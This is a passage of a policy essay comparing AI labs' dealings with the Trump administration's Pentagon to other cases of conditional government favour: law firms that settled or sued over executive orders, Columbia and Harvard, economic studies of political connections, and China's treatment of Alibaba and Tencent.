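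A Democratic Congress can't cancel the Pentagon's agreements by itself, but its committees can demand the contracts. Hegseth doesn't appear to have answered Warren publicly, and from January her party can issue subpoenas. If the drafts show that OpenAI or Google accepted much weaker limits than they described publicly, the labs would have to explain themselves to their customers and employees as well as to senators.

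The larger risk comes in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A president's favours are easy to reverse. In his order on state laws, Trump boasted that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry", and the next president could revoke Trump's orders just as quickly.

Suppose conforming earns a lab $150 million a year for the two years left of Trump's term, or $300 million in total. The lab thinks there is an even chance that the next administration will retaliate for four years. It breaks even if retaliation would cost it $150 million a year, because a 50% chance of losing $600 million is an expected loss of $300 million. An executive racing other labs may reasonably care much more about 2027 than about 2030, and sign anyway. The lab can also reduce the risk by keeping its leaders out of party politics, which costs much less than refusing a contract.

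A Democratic president might instead reward Anthropic for having resisted Trump, which would also be conditional patronage. If the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of Section 4713 survives, a future defense secretary could try to use it against xAI, whose owner helped to elect Trump. To fight the label, xAI might have to make the same First Amendment argument that Anthropic made to Judge Lin.

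## What do other cases of conditional government favour show?

It is too early to tell from the few AI companies involved whether conforming gives lasting protection, since their oldest known agreement for classified work under the new terms dates only from February 2026. Similar arrangements elsewhere have a longer record. Trump's orders against law firms began a year earlier, economists have studied political connections for decades, and the Chinese government has punished its technology companies and later repaired relations with them. Two important differences between these cases and the AI dispute are how hard the company is to replace and whether it can turn to an independent court.

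### The law firms that settled and the firms that sued

Early in his second term, Trump signed orders against law firms associated with his political rivals. According to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel their government contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that the orders also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms.

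The disclosure rule was similar to Hegseth's secondary boycott, but milder. Suppose a manufacturer sells the government $2 billion of equipment and pays one of these firms $5 million a year. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing those sales has an expected cost of $20 million, and many other firms can handle its next merger. The manufacturer would probably change lawyers even if no one ordered it to.

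Paul Weiss, a New York firm, settled within a week of receiving its order in March 2025. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff in an email that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm" (quoted in Michaels, 2026, *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP*). The firm had prepared to sue, but clients had already said they couldn't stay, and Karp thought the stigma would outlast a victory in court.

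Eight more firms then made deals to avoid orders or investigations. American Oversight (2025), a watchdog group, lists them as A&O Shearman, Cadwalader, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Milbank, Simpson Thacher, Skadden and Willkie Farr. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work and the others $100 million or $125 million each, for a total of $940 million. Some firms also changed how they operate. Willkie agreed to change its hiring and personnel policies in exchange for Trump's promise not to issue an order, according to a letter to the firm from Members of Congress (2025).

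Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won, before four different judges. In the first ruling, which ran to 102 pages, Judge Beryl Howell struck down the Perkins Coie order and compared it to the line in Shakespeare about killing all the lawyers, according to JURIST's *US judge rules Trump order against law firm Perkins Coie unconstitutional* (2025). In WilmerHale's case the court found retaliation that violated the First and Fifth Amendments, both of which Judge Lin later relied on. WilmerHale, which now represents Anthropic, knows this kind of case well and has its own stake in how courts treat retaliation.

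The Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit on March 2, 2026, that it would drop its appeal, then changed its mind, and the court let the appeal continue. At the hearing on May 14, the department's lawyer said that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, whatever the reason, even if it was a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

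That argument is less absurd than it sounds in the example, because judges have long been reluctant to decide whom a president must trust with secrets. This part of the case also matters most to AI labs, because they can't do classified work without clearances. If the government wins on this point, a future president could shut a lab out of that work without having to find a supply chain risk.

### Did settling end the demands?

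The ABA Journal's *After 4 BigLaw firms reach deals with Trump* reported that, soon after the first four deals, Trump told coal miners he would have the firms help with coal leasing and tariff negotiations. The firms understood their promises differently than he did. According to AlterNet's *'Complete independence'*, A&O Shearman wrote that its agreement covered veterans and other public servants, fairness in the justice system and fighting antisemitism, and didn't let the administration choose the firm's clients.

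Some law firms nevertheless worked for the Commerce Department on Trump's trade deals. In letters quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms With Trump Deals Probed by Democrats on Commerce Work*, Democratic lawmakers told the firms that this work "clearly falls outside of the scope" of what the firms had described. The lawmakers suspected that the coercion was continuing.

The firms have also found ways to deliver less than the administration's supporters expected. Most didn't reply when the Oversight Project, a conservative watchdog, asked for help, according to the ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals*. Before merging with Cadwalader, Hogan Lovells said it was not a party to any pledge. In OPB's *Trump's deals with law firms* (2025), veteran lawyers said the deals didn't appear legally valid. A vague and possibly unenforceable promise is easy to evade, but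 a firm also can't cite its terms to refuse when officials ask for more.

The Justice Department made further demands on law firms in July 2026, when it subpoenaed 14 of them and called their leaders to give sworn testimony. The American Bar Association had sued the administration over what it called a policy of intimidating law firms, and had requested the files of Boris Epshteyn, a personal lawyer to Trump who negotiated the deals with the firms. The department tried to block that request, then subpoenaed the firms for much the same material. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*, the department says it only wants the association to get the information from its own members, while legal observers see pressure to abandon the suit.

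The list included all nine firms that settled and the four that had sued. The subpoenas put the settled firms in a worse position than the firms that sued, which already have judgments against the executive orders targeting them. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the settled firms fear a new executive order if they resist.

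Masnick, a fierce critic of the deals, treats this as proof that settling failed. He also mentions that the legal commentator David Lat had said a few weeks earlier that things hadn't turned out so badly for these firms. Lat has a point, because none of the nine appears to have received a new order since it settled, and an order was the penalty they feared most. They have had more than a year of relative quiet, and may think that was worth $100 million of free work. The Daily Beast's *Storied Law Firm Pays Brutal Price for Surrendering to Trump* blames the deal for Cadwalader's loss of hundreds of employees, but lawyers leave firms for many reasons.

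Under the rule from the opening section, settling lowered *q*, the chance of the penalty, but not to zero. *C*, the cost of conforming, could still change because the administration kept finding new uses for the promises. A lab that signs a detailed contract is better protected against this than the law firms were. The AI companies' "morally binding" accord with the White House and Anthropic's promise to help develop a standard for releasing models are much more like the law firms' deals.

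Law firms are also easier to replace than frontier labs. A client can hire another firm in a day, while the Pentagon took more than six months to move its classified work off Claude. Being hard to replace therefore delayed Anthropic's loss of that work but did not prevent it. The law firms had a stronger legal position in one respect, because the government punished them mainly for whom they represented and employed, and there was no contract negotiation to make its motive less clear. This may help explain why they won every case in the trial courts while Anthropic won one of its two.

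Silence is better documented among lawyers than among AI researchers, because law firms have to put their names on court filings. Masnick writes that Lat found the biggest firms mostly missing from the many legal challenges to Trump's policies. Small firms, which are less afraid of retribution, have taken on much of the work, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*. Big firms already had commercial reasons to avoid suing the government before 2025, so the orders may not fully explain their absence.

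The universities faced a similar choice. Columbia settled in July 2025, agreeing to pay $221 million and accept an independent monitor in return for most of the $400 million in research grants the government had cancelled. The agreement is due to run until July 2028. Harvard sued, and in September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that cutting its funding was illegal retaliation for rejecting demands about its governance and policies. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*), and Harvard received most of what it was owed before the government appealed. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that on October 5, 2026, the government told a sceptical appeals court that the dispute was about contracts and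 belonged in a different court. The appeals court appears not to have ruled yet. Harvard is also defending a second victory, over its right to enrol foreign students. After Harvard sued, the education secretary said the government would deny all its future grant requests. A judge can more easily order the government to pay for past work than make it a willing partner, and Anthropic faces the same difficulty with the Pentagon.

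### How much is a political connection worth?

Lawsuits show what happens to particular firms, but not what government favour is worth in money. The economist Raymond Fisman estimated this for Indonesia under President Suharto in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001). He needed events that threatened companies' connections to Suharto but changed nothing else about them, because connected companies may earn more for other reasons, such as being better run or in richer industries. He used rumours about the health of Suharto, who was in his seventies, that sometimes reached the Jakarta stock exchange.

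A consulting firm had rated companies from 1 to 5 by how much they depended on Suharto. Fisman examined the share prices of 79 of them during six bouts of rumours between 1995 and 1997. Shares in the more dependent companies fell further each time, and the gap was larger when the rumour was more serious. For every 1 per cent the whole market fell because of the rumours, a company's shares fell roughly another 0.28 percentage points for each step up the scale.

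To get from rumours to the full value of the connection, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto suddenly died. They guessed about 20 per cent. The most dependent companies were four steps above the least dependent, so they would have lost an extra

0.28 × 4 × 20 ≈ 22 percentage points.

Nearly a quarter of such a company's value therefore seems to have come from its connection to one man. The estimate depends heavily on the bankers' figure, and would have been half as large if they had said 10 per cent.

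Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covers more than 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries. She counted a company as connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of government, or was close to one. About 3 per cent of companies qualified, and connected companies were more common in corrupt countries. When an officer or large shareholder entered politics, the company's shares rose by about 2 per cent on average. She found no clear rise when a politician joined the board.

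The effect can disappear where officials have less discretion. Fisman and four colleagues applied the same approach to Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president, who had a history of heart attacks. In *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (2012), they found that his ties to companies were worth nothing to shareholders, and attributed this to American institutions.

That conclusion was probably too optimistic. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Kermani and colleagues, 2016) examines the nomination of Timothy Geithner as treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. Over ten trading days, shares in financial firms with existing ties to him rose about 12 percentage points more than would otherwise be expected. They fell when a tax problem threatened his confirmation. The courts were as independent in Geithner's time as in Cheney's,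 but in a crisis the Treasury had to decide quickly which banks to help and how.

The most relevant American evidence on Trump comes from his first term, when companies could apply for exemptions from his tariffs on Chinese goods. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that donated to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, while those that donated to Democrats were less likely. This is a better guide to the AI labs than the Indonesian evidence because it concerns the same president and the same kind of decision. Officials judged each application separately and had wide discretion.

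These studies suggest that government favour matters most to AI labs when officials decide case by case, as with export licences or the list of customers who may use a new model early. Trump's second administration now makes many more such decisions about AI than it did in early 2025. A general preemption law would give a well-connected lab little advantage over its rivals, which is closer to the conditions in the Cheney study.

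The Indonesian figure itself doesn't apply to AI labs. Many of the companies closest to Suharto belonged to his children and friends. They depended on licences and monopolies that he could have given to someone else, and the courts were unlikely to help them if he did. The leading labs earn most of their money from private customers, who would still want a good model under another president. Signing a contract clause also doesn't make a lab's chief executive as close to Trump as Suharto's children and friends were to him. Musk has come closer to that than anyone else who runs a frontier lab, and even he fell out with Trump.

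A patron's protection may not last, and Fisman's method also measures how much a company loses when the patron leaves power. When Suharto resigned in 1998, the companies whose connections to him had been worth the most had the most to lose.

### China's technology companies after 2020

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai to an audience that included senior financial officials. He accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and complained that regulators stifled innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest offering up to that time. Regulators summoned him on November 2. The Shanghai exchange halted the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

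Regulators had a real worry about Ant apart from Ma's speech, because it arranged huge numbers of small loans and left banks with nearly all the risk. Ant kept only about 2 per cent of the loans on its own books. Draft rules published on the day regulators summoned Ma would have required it to fund at least 30 per cent, and investors had priced the shares without knowing about these rules. The timing suggests that the speech hastened the decision to stop the share sale, but an investor might reasonably have wanted it stopped anyway.

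Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and that July Ant paid a fine of roughly $1 billion. A share buyback the same month valued Ant at about $79 billion, down from more than $300 billion before the halted sale.

Staying quiet didn't protect other companies from changes in policy. Pony Ma (no relation), who founded and runs the games and messaging company Tencent, was known for keeping a low profile. In August 2021 the government limited children to three hours of online games a week, which hit one of Tencent's main businesses. Tencent also promised about $15 billion for social causes that year, as the government pressed rich companies to share their wealth. The gaming rule applied to every company and may have been good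 for children, so it wasn't a punishment for anything Pony Ma had said.

The Chinese government softened once it needed the companies more. China's economy had slowed, and the country was competing with the United States in AI, where Alibaba makes some of China's best models. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs to a televised meeting, and Jack Ma sat in the front row. By then Ma had obeyed for more than four years and no longer controlled Ant, which had still not gone public. The government's need and Ma's compliance both help explain the invitation, and similar factors help explain Anthropic's better relations with the White House.

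Alipay had around a billion users, so the Chinese government could hardly have closed it, but it kept the service running and changed who controlled it. For a frontier lab this is a more worrying precedent than a lost contract, because having a product nobody can replace may protect the business without protecting the people who run it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was partly similar, since it would have given the Pentagon Claude without Anthropic's limits.

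The biggest difference is in the courts. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so Ma had no realistic way to challenge the decision to halt the sale or have a judge examine the regulators' motives. Anthropic got an injunction within a month and made officials' emails and memos public. But an export order takes effect faster than American courts can act, and the Commerce Department, not a judge, let Anthropic put its models back online in the summer.
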